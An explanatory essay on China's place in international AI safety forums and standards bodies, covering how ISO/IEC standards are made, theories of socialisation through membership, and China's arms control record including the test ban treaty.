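# China's inclusion in international AI safety forums and standards bodies

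## Which forums and standards bodies are at issue, and where does China sit in them?

Since 2023 governments have set up several international forums to study the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Older organisations that write technical standards have also taken up AI. Chinese companies build some of the world's strongest models, and governments disagree over how far China should take part in this work. Supporters expect regular contact to draw China towards shared safety norms, while opponents expect China to weaken those norms, gain technology, or use its seat for prestige.

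Inclusion here means any formal participation in a body, such as signing a declaration, sending experts, having observer status or being a full member. China already has some part in most of these bodies, so the dispute is often more about the terms of its participation than about whether to admit it.

### Four kinds of body

The best guide to the value of a seat in an international body is what the body produces. The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, bring ministers and company heads together for a few days. Each summit ends in a declaration that governments may sign but no court enforces.

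Technical networks produce shared testing methods. The main one is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the Network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In 2026 they completed their first joint guidance, which advises outside evaluators on how to choose benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, and bring out a model's full capabilities. The guidance is voluntary, but it is useful because laboratories that test in the same way can compare results.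 China is not a member, though it presents its China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the institutes.

Standards bodies write specifications exact enough that an auditor can check a product or a company's procedures against them, or that different firms can make equipment that works together.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies, neither of which can issue binding rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and report on the evidence about AI's capabilities and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a recurring meeting open to all UN member states.

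China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025. It is an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai and outside the UN system, as Caixin Global (2026) reported at its launch. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists WAICO's priorities in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*: training and access to technology for developing countries, matching AI suppliers with users, and supporting the UN's work. Safety is among WAICO's stated aims, but capacity building comes first. SESEC leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards in practice.

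### How ISO and IEC make a standard

The two largest standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their members represent about 97 per cent of the world's population, according to *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), a report from the Sydney-based United States Studies Centre. Each country has one national member in each organisation. The American member is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, and the Chinese member is the Standardization Administration of China, which is part of the state's market regulator.

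ISO and IEC do their work in technical committees and subcommittees. A national member runs each committee and provides its secretariat. Below the committees are working groups of experts, each led by a convenor. Researchers often measure influence in ISO and IEC by counting secretariats and convenorships, partly because they lack better data. The United States Studies Centre points out that good data on influence would require the organisations to publish voting patterns or numbers of submissions.

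A standard usually begins with a proposal from a national member. The committee votes on it, and the project goes ahead only if several members (four or five, depending on the committee's size) also promise to send experts. A working group then writes a draft. Its experts take part as individuals, although national members nominate them and many work for companies with an interest in the result. A multinational firm can pay for staff in several countries to take part, each through a different national member, so counting experts by country misses some of the companies' influence.

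The draft then goes to the committee, where national members comment on it and seek consensus. The ISO/IEC Directives, the shared rule book, define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on a substantial issue from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus therefore does not require unanimity, and the committee's leaders must judge which objections are sustained and substantial.

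The formal vote comes next, at the enquiry stage, when every national member may cast one vote. A draft passes if at least two thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members (those that have undertaken to work actively and to vote) are in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions do not count. If all the members of a committee with 31 participating members vote for or against, and no other country votes, eight votes against can stop a draft. A single country cannot pass or block a draft alone, so it needs allies or has to persuade the experts earlier in the process.

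The main committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a subcommittee of the two organisations' joint committee on information technology. ISO and IEC set it up in October 2017, and it met in Beijing the following April (DigiChina, *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table*, 2018). By the end of 2020, ISO listed 31 participating and 16 observing members, with ANSI as the secretariat. Its working groups then covered foundational standards, data, trustworthiness, use cases and computational methods. These subjects concern the whole AI industry, and none of the groups focused specifically on frontier models.

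### How ITU and 3GPP differ

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency whose members are states. Companies can join as sector members. They pay a fee, send engineers and submit proposals, and they supply much of the technical text. ITU calls its standards Recommendations. Only the member states decide whether to approve Recommendations that have consequences for regulation or policy, so a government can use its diplomats as well as its engineers at ITU.

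The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) writes the specifications for mobile networks, including 5G, and has no seats for states. Seven standards organisations from the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea, India and China run it as partners. A company joins through one of the seven, and its delegates argue for its proposals in working groups that try to reach consensus and can vote if they fail. 3GPP does not write rules for AI safety, but it is relevant here as a precedent because Chinese companies have taken part in it on a large scale.

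In ISO and IEC, "China" means a state agency; in ITU, it means a government; and in 3GPP, it means companies with their own commercial interests.

### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

ISO standards are voluntary in themselves, and any compulsion to follow them comes from elsewhere, most directly from law. The European Union's AI Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves much of the technical detail to European standards. Once the European Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. European bodies can adopt ISO and IEC texts for this purpose, but those texts do not automatically fit the Act. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how an organisation should manage its AI systems, has been complicated to adopt in the EU alongside the Act, according to the United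 States Studies Centre.

In China the line between voluntary and compulsory standards is less clear. DigiChina, which analyses Chinese technology policy, noted in 2018 that domestic standards often fill in the details of higher-level laws, and that auditors can hold companies to them even where they are not formally binding. An international standard that China adopts domestically may therefore work much like regulation.

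Standards also take effect through procurement, though less visibly. When a ministry or large company requires a standard in its tender, a supplier that cannot show a certificate cannot win the contract.

Trade law also favors including China in standards bodies. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant existing international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or unsuitable. In 2000 a WTO committee agreed that international standards bodies should be open, without discrimination, to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, and China joined the WTO in 2001. A group of like-minded states could still write AI specifications without China, but it would have trouble getting them accepted as international standards in a trade dispute. The Network doesn't face this constraint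 because it writes guidance for evaluators, so it can choose its members.

Money is also at stake, because when a specification relies on a patented technique, as 5G does, the patent's owner collects royalties from the companies that build to it. DigiChina quotes a popular Chinese saying that ranks companies that write standards first, those that develop technology second, and those that only make products third.

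### The grades of inclusion and China's present place

A country that signs a text does not have to take any further part in the work. A country may also have experts who serve in a personal capacity, as the members of the UN panel do. Their government may learn a lot from them, but it formally has no seat or vote.

Observers attend meetings and read papers but lack full voting rights. In ISO, observing members can comment on committee drafts and, like all national members, vote at the enquiry stage, but they can't vote in committee ballots. Full members vote at every stage, and some also hold posts such as a secretariat or convenorship. Founders have the most say because they help write the rules of admission.

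Some concerns about inclusion grow more than others when an observer becomes a full member. An observer can already read much of what a member reads, so observer status is not much safer for a government that fears losing sensitive information. It is a good deal safer for one that fears dilution (the weakening of a shared rule so that a reluctant member will accept it), because an observer has much less power to hold up a text.

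China's place in the main bodies in December 2026 was as follows.

| Body | What it produces | China's place |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Declarations | Participant; signed at Bletchley Park (2023) and Paris (2025), but not the Seoul ministerial statement (2024) |
| The Network | Guidance on testing | Not a member |
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | Standards for AI | Participating member, with a vote |
| ITU | Telecommunication standards | Member state; Chinese companies are sector members |
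| 3GPP | Specifications for mobile networks | No state seats; a Chinese standards association is one of the seven partners, and Chinese companies are members |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Reports | No state seats; Chinese experts serve as individuals |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Debate | Entitled to take part, as a UN member state |
| WAICO | Training, access to technology, cooperation projects | Proposer, founding member and host |
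| US-China AI dialogue | Exchanges on risk; a channel for AI incidents | One of the two parties |

The Network is the only body in the table that does not include China. In the older standards organisations, China participates about as fully as a country can. The United States Studies Centre counted it as a participating member of 763 ISO committees in 2024, more than any major Western power, and of 195 of the IEC's 216 committees. No one can realistically decide whether to let China into ISO, but other members can still affect how much influence it has there.

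WAICO's legal status is not quite settled. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and the number had reached 38 by November. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first founding member to ratify and that the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, on the Russian business site Klerk.ru, gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting the agreement, so the date may apply only to the decree.

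According to SESEC, any state can join WAICO, and its council can admit observers. SESEC lists 37 members, none of which is a G7 country or an EU member state. One of them, Kenya, also belongs to the Network, so membership of one has not ruled out membership of the other.

China's dialogue with the United States is the smallest of these forums, and only the two governments have to agree. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead it and had held a first session by late September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The Taiwanese outlet UDN gave 27 November as the date of the next session in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The two sides plan to share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The United States, a member of the Network, would then be discussing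 privately with China some of what the Network discusses without China.

Whether China's seats in these bodies do any good depends on whether years of membership change how a state acts at home, and on whether the state softens a body's rules or steers its output. A list of seats cannot show either effect, and both can happen in the same organisation. The practical question for governments is which rules of admission, voting and disclosure determine the outcome.

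## How could membership of an international body change what a state does?

If membership draws China towards shared norms, it will do so through the officials and experts who go to the meetings, and the colleagues and superiors they report to. Political scientists call this process socialisation, in which members of a group take on its norms through regular contact. For it to work, contact has to change how delegates think or act, and that change then has to reach national policy.

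### What contact can do to a delegate

In *Social States*, a book on China's part in international security institutions from 1980 to 2000, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston distinguishes three processes: mimicking, social influence and persuasion. To see how they differ, suppose a ministry sends an engineer to a working group that writes guidance on testing AI models.

Mimicking means copying a group's procedures and language to cope in an unfamiliar setting. An engineer who does not yet know how the group works writes her papers in its format, borrows its vocabulary and objects only when others would. Her ministry may need a small office to answer the group's questions. None of this requires anyone to agree with the group's aims. The office may in time attract people who care about testing, but the state may equally never go beyond copying, especially once the group asks for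 something expensive.

Under social influence, a state changes its conduct to gain standing or avoid shame, without changing its beliefs. For example, the engineer finds her delegation alone in opposing a draft. Other delegates are cool towards her, she reports home that the country looks obstructive, and her government drops its objection. Johnston's 2001 article *Treating International Institutions as Social Environments* called this "public conformity without private acceptance". *Do Intergovernmental Organizations Have a Socialization Effect on Member State Preferences?* (Chelotti, Dasandi and Jankin, 2022) quotes the phrase and gives an example of the pressure from a German diplomat at the UN. The diplomat said that Cyprus had wanted to abstain on a resolution about Georgia, and that in such cases other EU members tell the country's representatives that they are standing in the way of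 consensus. Such pressure fails if a government does not value the group's opinion, and it has little effect on conduct that outsiders cannot see.

Persuasion changes what an actor does by changing what it believes. Suppose an engineer is convinced by evidence that a certain fault in AI models is dangerous and that a certain test finds it. She would then recommend the test even if no foreign colleague asked about it, and she would not have to become less loyal to her country to do so. Taninchev (2015), in *Intergovernmental Organizations, Interaction, and Member State Interest Convergence*, argues that persuasion can work by spreading ideas about cause and effect, without a shift in national identity.

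The reason a state changes its behaviour affects how long the change lasts. The political scientist Jeffrey Checkel, in *Persuasion in International Institutions*, argues that compliance based on incentives is fragile, because people recalculate when the incentives change, while compliance based on a new belief should last. This matters for AI testing because much of it takes place inside companies, where foreign governments can't see it.

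### How a new belief reaches policy

A delegate who is persuaded of a new idea changes what her state does only if her government acts on it. According to Bondanella's doctoral dissertation, *Intergovernmental Organizations and the Determinants of Member State Interest Convergence* (2009), the delegate has to bring the idea home, and people with the power to redefine the state's interests have to adopt it and build it into domestic institutions. Many delegates lack that power, and some staff of international secretariats never return to national policymaking. Ministers have the power, but their meetings are more political, and people defending a public position are harder to persuade. The delegates most open to a new idea may therefore be the least able to put it into practice.

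How many people an international body must persuade to change a state's policy depends on the country. In *Why Comply?*, Checkel (2001) compared how Ukraine and Germany responded to new norms on citizenship and minority rights from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. Ukraine had few experienced officials, because Moscow had taken the major decisions in Soviet times. Petro Chaliy, who headed the citizenship department in the presidential administration, had been a constitutional law researcher. Checkel interviewed him, his close collaborators and the Westerners who dealt with him, and compared his writings from before and after. He concluded that Western experts had changed minds in Ukraine, partly because the officials were so new to the subject. Power was also centralised there, so persuading a few people could have a large effect.

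Germany had a citizenship law dating from 1913 and a constitution that tied membership of the nation to descent. Beliefs about citizenship were entrenched there, and European norms had their effect mainly through political pressure. Churches, trade unions and the liberal media campaigned on citizenship, and politicians weighed what they might lose by resisting. Checkel picked the two countries because he expected them to differ in this way, and he describes the case studies as plausibility probes, not rigorous tests.

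Even well-placed delegates come to international meetings from ministries with their own habits and interests, and they return to those ministries afterwards. Checkel reports a consensus among his collaborators that no study can explain socialisation inside the EU without taking these existing ties into account.

### When persuasion is likely

Drawing on social psychology, Checkel identified five conditions that make persuasion more likely. The first is that the subject is new, or that a crisis or an obvious policy failure gives people a reason to look at fresh information. The second is that the listener has few settled beliefs that conflict with the message, which makes newcomers good candidates. It also helps if the speaker is a respected member of a group that the listener belongs to or wants to join, if the speaker argues seriously instead of lecturing, and if the conversation takes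 place in private, away from politics. Johnston's 2001 article points to similar circumstances. Checkel notes that newcomers from China, a strong state, were open to persuasion, as were those from weaker states in Eastern Europe.

Two expert committees that the Council of Europe set up in the early 1990s illustrate these conditions. One dealt with national minorities, a subject the war in Bosnia had made highly contentious. At one of its first sessions, France and Turkey both declared that they had no national minorities, and its members bargained from fixed positions throughout the committee's five years. The other dealt with nationality, then a rather dull question of immigration procedures, and did some of its work in a small group. People in that group debated what nationality meant, and in at least two cases someone appeared to rethink the question fundamentally. Checkel based this account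 on five rounds of interviews over five years and on confidential summaries of the meetings. The result is modest, and because the successful group was both smaller and less political than the other committee, the comparison cannot show which feature mattered more.

Scholars disagree about whether persuasion works better in private. Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink, who studied the spread of human-rights norms, suggest that politicians who adopt the language of rights in public find it hard to back away from what they have said and eventually come to believe it. Checkel doubts this because they don't clearly explain how strategic talk turns into belief. If Risse and his colleagues are right, signing a summit declaration could be a useful first step, whereas Checkel's view implies that closed technical meetings are more likely to work.

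### Incentives and selection

Rationalist scholars explain the same conduct without socialisation. They argue that governments form their preferences at home, and that membership changes only the rewards and penalties they face and what they know about other states. A government that learns that its rivals test AI models before release may decide that it can do so too without falling behind, even though its aims are the same. Rationalists can therefore agree that membership is useful, but they expect the benefit to last only as long as the incentives do.

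Membership may have no effect at all on what a state does. On this explanation, known as selection, states join bodies whose aims they already share, or they change course for domestic reasons and join afterwards. Members would then behave differently from non-members, but membership would not be the cause. Selection also complicates comparisons between individuals, since people who already like international work are more likely to seek it out.

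The accounts differ most clearly about what happens after a state has joined and has collected the rewards for joining.

| Account | Before joining | After joining, with the entry rewards spent |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Little change, because there is little contact | Conduct moves towards the group's norms and stays there, even when no one is watching |
| Social influence | Some change, if the state wants the group's approval | The change lasts while the state cares what the group thinks and others can see its conduct |
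| Mimicking | Little change | Procedures and vocabulary come to match the group's, but aims may not |
| Incentives | The largest change, to meet the terms of entry | The change stops or reverses unless new rewards appear |
| Selection | The state already agrees, or changes for its own reasons | No further change because of membership |

Comparing a state's behaviour before and after it joins a body is most informative when membership is valuable and hard to get. An invitation to an AI summit requires no reforms at home, so an explanation based on incentives predicts little change before or after the meeting. If the state's policies then stayed the same, that would not show whether it had been persuaded.

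### What the statistical studies found

Researchers have tested these ideas on large numbers of states. They cannot observe beliefs directly, so many use votes in the UN General Assembly as a public record of what governments want. One common score compares two states' votes over a year. Its simplified form is 1 − 2d/D, where d is the distance between the two states' positions and D is the largest distance possible. Two states that always vote alike score 1, and two that always take opposite sides score −1.

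Bearce and Bondanella (2007), in *Intergovernmental Organizations, Socialization, and Member-State Interest Convergence*, found that the interests of two states grow more alike when they belong to the same organisations, both worldwide and within regions. The pattern fitted a slow process better than a quick response to new information. Shared membership of organisations with little formal machinery had no effect. The effect also weakened as the gap in power between the two states grew, which Bearce and Bondanella link to the theory that great powers often use organisations to coerce others.

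The second limit is less discouraging for China than it may look, because the power gap between China and the United States is much smaller than the gap between China and Kenya. For short gatherings such as the AI summits, the finding about unstructured bodies is more serious.

For her dissertation, Bondanella counted the committees, working groups and technical divisions within international organisations that pairs of states shared between 1970 and 1995. Pairs that shared more of them converged more, although the effects were small. Secretariat and technical divisions had a stronger effect than meetings of ministers, which she had expected to matter most. This fits Checkel's view that people are easier to persuade in less political settings. In her 2015 article, published under the name Taninchev, she again found more convergence in organisations that allow more interaction, though the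 results contradicted one of her three hypotheses.

Bondanella also found that pairs of autocracies, and pairs of one autocracy and one democracy, converged more than pairs of democracies. She had expected democracies to persuade each other most easily. She suggests that democracies may already agree on so much that they have little room to move closer. The result does not support the idea that contact between democracies and an autocracy is pointless.

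However, UN votes are an imperfect guide to what governments believe. Chelotti and colleagues point out that states sometimes vote in return for aid and often vote in blocs. EU diplomats told them that member states coordinate on almost every resolution. Bondanella's models allow for pairs of states that habitually vote together, but a bloc that becomes more disciplined over time could still look like a group of states whose interests are converging.

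Chelotti and his co-authors studied speeches at the UN General Debate, held every September, because EU members do not coordinate what they say there. They compared the words in all UN members' speeches from 1971 to 2014 with those in the EU's own speech. They scored the speeches on two scales, one running from the Russian speech to the EU speech and the other from the American speech to the EU speech. They then estimated how far a country's score moved when it applied to join the EU, when it became an official candidate and when it became a member. Their models allowed for lasting differences between countries, worldwide trends, and changes in wealth, trade and democracy.

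Membership moved countries towards the EU more than applying or becoming a candidate did. Across 162 countries, it shifted scores by about 0.2 on both scales, compared with roughly 0.1 for an application and 0.1 for candidate status. The effects of the two earlier stages also appeared in some versions of the model but not others. Members did not drift away after joining, and on the Russian scale they kept moving towards the EU. This pattern does not fit an explanation based on incentives, under which countries should have moved most while they were trying to get in and then drifted back.

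The ten countries that joined the EU in 2004, mostly from Central and Eastern Europe, illustrate the result. In 1995 the Central and Eastern European applicants backed only about a quarter of the EU foreign-policy declarations they were invited to support. Several sided with the United States over Iraq shortly before they joined. After accession, the ten spoke less about security in their own region and more about climate change, gender equality and development aid. The gap between them and the six founding members on the themes most typical of EU members closed only after they joined.

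This study is the best evidence that membership can change more than short-term calculations, but its method counts words, so a diplomat who has only picked up the vocabulary used in Brussels scores much like one who has changed her mind. The study is therefore better at separating socialisation from the rewards of accession than at separating persuasion from mimicry. It also measures foreign-policy speeches, which may be a poor guide to how a government regulates its companies.

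Older research on individuals gives more reason for caution. Pollack (1998), in *Constructivism, Social Psychology, and Elite Attitude Change*, reviewed surveys from the 1960s and 1970s of people who had travelled abroad, sat in international assemblies or worked with the UN and the European Community. The researchers had expected these people to become more international or more European in outlook, but found little or no evidence that they did. Many participants did hold favourable views, which Pollack attributes to self-selection, since people with those views had been more likely to take part.

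The surveys and the later statistics do not flatly contradict each other, because Pollack's sources mostly measured loyalty and general outlook, and an official can change her mind about a technical risk without coming to like the UN more. The surveys show how easily a group of friendly, well-informed delegates can give a false impression of success. A sympathetic Chinese scientist at an AI meeting, for example, may have held the same views before she arrived.

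### Why the EU is the most favourable case

Chelotti and his colleagues chose the EU partly because it is the organisation most likely to show an effect. Its institutions are more developed than those of any other international body. In foreign policy alone, 30 to 40 working parties meet below the level of ambassadors, and foreign ministers meet every month. Many of the countries that joined after the Cold War also wanted to become part of the West and accepted Western governments as teachers. If socialisation had failed under these conditions, it would be hard to expect it anywhere, but its success in the EU is much weaker evidence that it would work in bodies without them.

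Chelotti and colleagues see grounds for applying their result beyond the EU. EU foreign policy works largely by agreement among governments, and the EU has far weaker powers to compel its members there than it has over trade or competition, which makes it more like other international organisations. But the similarity is limited to the decision rules. A country that joins the EU also enters a single market and a legal order that affect most of its ministries, and its officials meet their counterparts constantly. China has much less contact with other governments at an AI summit.

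China also differs from the new EU members in being a great power with its own ideas about international order, and it does not need other governments' approval to count itself a success. Its delegates are no longer newcomers in the older standards bodies. Some of Checkel's conditions could still hold. The risks of frontier AI are a new subject for officials everywhere, and engineers in a technical committee may respect each other's expertise. Because China's government is centralised, a few persuaded officials could have a large effect, as in Ukraine, if they have influence with the leadership. But centralisation also lets the leadership ignore or overrule them.

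### Influence in the other direction

Most of this research treats the newcomer as the one who changes. Kobayashi, Krause and Yuan (2022), in *Pathways to socialisation*, argue that this teacher-and-student model comes mainly from Eastern Europe after 1989 and suits few other cases. They argue that rising powers may adopt the dominant norms in order to compete with the countries that wrote them. After 1868, Japan's leaders studied Western institutions and remade their own on similar lines, largely so that Japan could resist the Western powers and later challenge them. Kobayashi and colleagues see a similar motive in China's approach to UN peacekeeping, which moved from rejection to passive acceptance and then to active learning.

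A competitive motive is not necessarily bad for safety. If China tested its AI models carefully to outdo the United States, the tests would still find faults. But a state that masters a group's norms also gains the standing to argue about what they should be.

New members can also persuade older ones. Bondanella treats an organisation as a place where all members can persuade each other. Few governments have long-settled beliefs about frontier AI, so a Chinese delegation with good evidence might convince the others and improve a rule. A powerful newcomer can also use means other than argument, by sending more experts, offering help to smaller members, or holding out for a weaker text.

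A score based on pairs of states would rise in all these cases, because it measures whether two states have moved closer but not which of them moved. In the EU the direction was fairly clear, since the countries that joined in 2004 took up themes that the founders already stressed. There may be no such settled starting point for China in a body that is still writing its first rules. Researchers would then have to compare successive drafts of a rule with each other and with what China does at home.

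## Did joining arms control bodies change China's conduct?

Arms control is the security field in which scholars have looked hardest for signs that membership changed China. China joined late, with few specialists and a habit of denouncing arms treaties as tools of the superpowers. Other states had already settled many of the norms, so it is fairly easy to see which way any influence ran. Arms treaties also restrict weapons, so signing one can mean giving up useful military capabilities.

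### Johnston's four cases

In *Social States*, Johnston tries to explain why China, a rising power, joined security institutions between 1980 and 2000 even though they constrained it and, in his view, added nothing to its relative power. He based the book on more than 120 interviews with Chinese officials and with North American, Japanese and Singaporean practitioners.

He sees mimicking in the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva that China joined around 1980. The foreign ministry needed people who could write working papers and answer technical arguments, so it built up a group of experts who copied the way other delegations worked. Chinese diplomats denounced less and made more technical points. As the negotiations became faster and more complicated, these experts took the lead in coordinating policy between ministries, competing with the army and the nuclear weapons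 establishment. China now had officials with a professional interest in staying in the talks.

Johnston credits social influence for China's acceptance of two agreements in 1996, the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty and a revised landmine protocol under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The protocol set manufacturing standards meant to make mines less dangerous to civilians. Both agreements went against the interests of the Chinese military, which wanted to finish its nuclear programme and earned money from selling mines. China's diplomats looked for compromises that would spare the country condemnation.

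Johnston's example of persuasion is the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue organised by the Southeast Asian states. He argues that by taking part, Chinese officials came to believe that states in the region could cooperate on security instead of each looking after only itself. Such a change in belief is difficult to prove. The French political scientist David Ambrosetti, reviewing Johnston in 2010, objected that the argument relies on official speeches and press coverage and does not rule out the simpler explanation that China wanted a regional counterweight to American pressure.

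China began publishing white papers after it joined the ASEAN Regional Forum. Gill and Medeiros (2000), in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, report that the forum's members agreed in August 1995 to encourage statements of defence policy. China published its first white paper on arms control about three months later. A foreign ministry official told them that the impetus for a second paper, in 1998, came directly from the forum, and the drafters timed it for that year's meeting in Manila. Both papers mostly repeated known positions. China gave up little by publishing them, so they are better evidence that it cared how its neighbours saw it than that its generals had come to believe in openness.

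### What the test ban cost China

The test ban treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. Rohan Mukherjee's *Ascending Order* (2022) describes China as the biggest potential spoiler when the talks were about to begin, because China had long seen test bans as a way for the larger nuclear powers to lock in their lead. That view had some basis, since China had carried out 45 tests by the time it stopped, against more than 1,000 by the United States. Sun Xiangli, a physicist who worked in China's nuclear weapons complex, compared the nuclear powers' programmes in *Implications of a Comprehensive Test Ban for China's Security Policy* (1997) and concluded that a ban would constrain China's more than any other.

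The weapons scientists and much of the military argued that China was not technically ready to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. They used the time before signing to test more often. Gill and Medeiros count six tests in the 25 months to July 1996, about twice China's usual pace, some of them outside the normal testing season. In Geneva, Chinese negotiators slowed the talks by asking for an exception for "peaceful" nuclear explosions and raising objections about verification. In June 1996 China announced that it would test once more and then stop, and soon afterwards it dropped its main objections. It carried out the last test on 29 July and signed on 24 September.

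China also won some points in the treaty text and lost others. Zou Yunhua, a Chinese officer who served with the delegation, writes in *China and the CTBT Negotiations* (1998) that China held firm on two matters late in the talks. It feared that other states would abuse on-site inspections, and it insisted that every state able to test, including India, Israel and Pakistan, join before the treaty took effect.

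China gave way on inspections under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It wanted them to require approval by two thirds of the 51-member Executive Council, or 34 votes, but the final text requires only 30, according to Alam and Singh (2026) in *The Return of Nuclear Testing*. China had more success on entry into force. The treaty takes effect only when 44 listed states have ratified it, and thirty years later some still have not. Other states also accepted this condition, but China's insistence on it helped produce a treaty that still lacks full legal force.

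### Why did China sign?

After France finished its last series of nuclear tests in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which lie near the Chinese test site, formally protested. Many developing countries, which China had courted for decades, wanted the test ban treaty. When China announced its moratorium, it said the decision was partly a response to appeals from states without nuclear weapons. Johnston sees this as social influence, because the treaty put China at a military disadvantage and no government had offered enough compensation to make up for it. He also considers China's belligerence towards Taiwan in the same years, which makes it harder to see the signature as part of a general effort to please Washington. Ambrosetti replies that a different part of the Chinese government may have been responsible for the missile firings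 near Taiwan, with a different audience in mind.

A rationalist can point to several material reasons for signing. Japan suspended grant aid after a Chinese test in May 1995 and considered extending the sanction to its much larger soft loans. After China signed, the two governments began negotiating a loan package of about $5.3 billion, and in March 1997 Japan said it would restore the grants. A former Chinese negotiator recalled in China Daily (2014) that the United States had also pressed China to sign. Signing may also have constrained China's military less than it appeared to. China later said it had mastered the neutron bomb and warhead miniaturisation by the end of the 1980s, and Eric Arnett, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), judged that improving missiles had become more important than improving warheads.

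The dates are a problem for both sides' explanations. According to Zou, China declared in October 1993, before the negotiations opened, that it would work to conclude the treaty by the end of 1996. Gill and Medeiros infer that the leadership had decided by then to sign in principle, possibly expecting to keep testing until the treaty took effect or to use the exception for peaceful explosions. If they are right, neither Japan's sanctions nor China's isolation in 1996 explains the original decision. Pressure during the talks turned a promise that had seemed to require fairly little of China into one that required a lot.

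This sequence fits what political scientists call rhetorical entrapment. *Coercive Engagement*, a chapter on American policy towards China, argues that the United States and its allies held Chinese leaders to their public commitments until going back on them became too embarrassing. This did not require anyone in Beijing to adopt a new norm. Social influence and entrapment both depend on a government caring about its reputation, but entrapment also requires an earlier promise.

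Status may also explain China's conduct. In 9DASHLINE's *In Conversation with Dr Rohan Mukherjee* (2023), Mukherjee says that China tends to cooperate with institutions that treat it as the equal of the Western great powers. The test ban talks treated China as an equal to an unusual degree, as the five recognised nuclear powers consulted weekly and took turns in the chair.

China's standing also mattered in the internal debate, as far as outsiders know. The foreign ministry told the leadership that China's image as a responsible great power was at stake, that it needed a peaceful setting for economic growth, and that the treaty would encourage the United States and Russia to disarm. The leaders overruled the military. Gill and Medeiros stress that the public case for the treaty was based on national interest and did not reflect a new belief in cooperative security. There is good evidence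 that reputation mattered, but little that the leadership came to see nuclear testing as wrong. As Ambrosetti complains, no one can cleanly separate reputation from material interest here. A government that wants foreign loans and trade has practical reasons to avoid being an outcast.

### How a Chinese arms control community grew

The foreign ministry could win that argument because it had people able to make it. In 1997 it set up a department for arms control and disarmament, even as the ministry and the rest of the bureaucracy were shrinking. By then, universities, weapons institutes and military academies had their own specialists. Gill and Medeiros found that these people were forming like-minded groups across organisations and had become more willing to seek outside advice, including from foreigners.

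Foreign scientists had helped create this community. Chinese weapons scientists and their colleagues formed a Scientists Group on Arms Control, which from 1988 met regularly with a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. Sun and Zou both published their studies of the test ban through Stanford University's arms control centre. These contacts gave Chinese specialists a technical vocabulary they shared with their foreign counterparts, and gave some of them a reason to work on subjects that offered no career path in China.

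Contacts with the Americans seem to have produced a group of Chinese participants who could judge a treaty on its details, some of whom then argued for it. But the contacts did not make the Chinese agree with the Americans. Notes held by the Federation of American Scientists, apparently from one such exchange, record the objection that a test ban would merely freeze the superiority of the United States and Russia. Sun reached a similar view in a paper written after a stay in the American research world. Yet a serving officer in the Chinese army had written as early as 1994 that a test ban was inevitable.

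The best account of one such person changing policy comes from Sha Zukang, China's chief test ban negotiator, in *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (Heilmann, 2016). He describes working with American officials for almost three years towards an indefinite extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. When he arrived in New York for the 1995 conference that had to decide the length of the extension, he learned that Beijing had settled on 25 years instead. He set out to reverse the decision and succeeded.

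Sha used three arguments to persuade his superiors. First, most sponsors of the indefinite extension were developing countries, and China did not like to oppose their wishes. Second, a limit of 25 years might encourage states to prepare for the day the treaty lapsed. Third, more than 90 of the 178 parties already supported an indefinite extension, which was enough to pass it. Only the second argument concerns the danger of nuclear weapons. Sha was clearly committed to the goal, and he says he felt he owed something to the people he had worked with, but he won over his superiors by appealing to China's friendships and the futility of resisting. A delegate's beliefs can therefore influence policy even if his government does not share them. An obvious weakness of this account is that Sha gave it 21 years later and is its hero.

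### Where pressure failed, and how far to trust the evidence

In 1997 most of the world's governments agreed in Ottawa to ban anti-personnel mines. China refused to sign, a year after accepting the weaker protocol in Geneva. Its military had much the same interest in mines in both years, so the difference was the forum and which other states stayed out. Campaign groups and middle-sized states had taken the Ottawa process outside the usual UN negotiations, and the United States, Russia and India also stayed out, so China was in no danger of standing alone. China still says it supports the humanitarian aims, and it trains deminers, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's page on China. Johnston discusses this refusal and China's resistance to criticism of its human rights record as cases in which social pressure failed.

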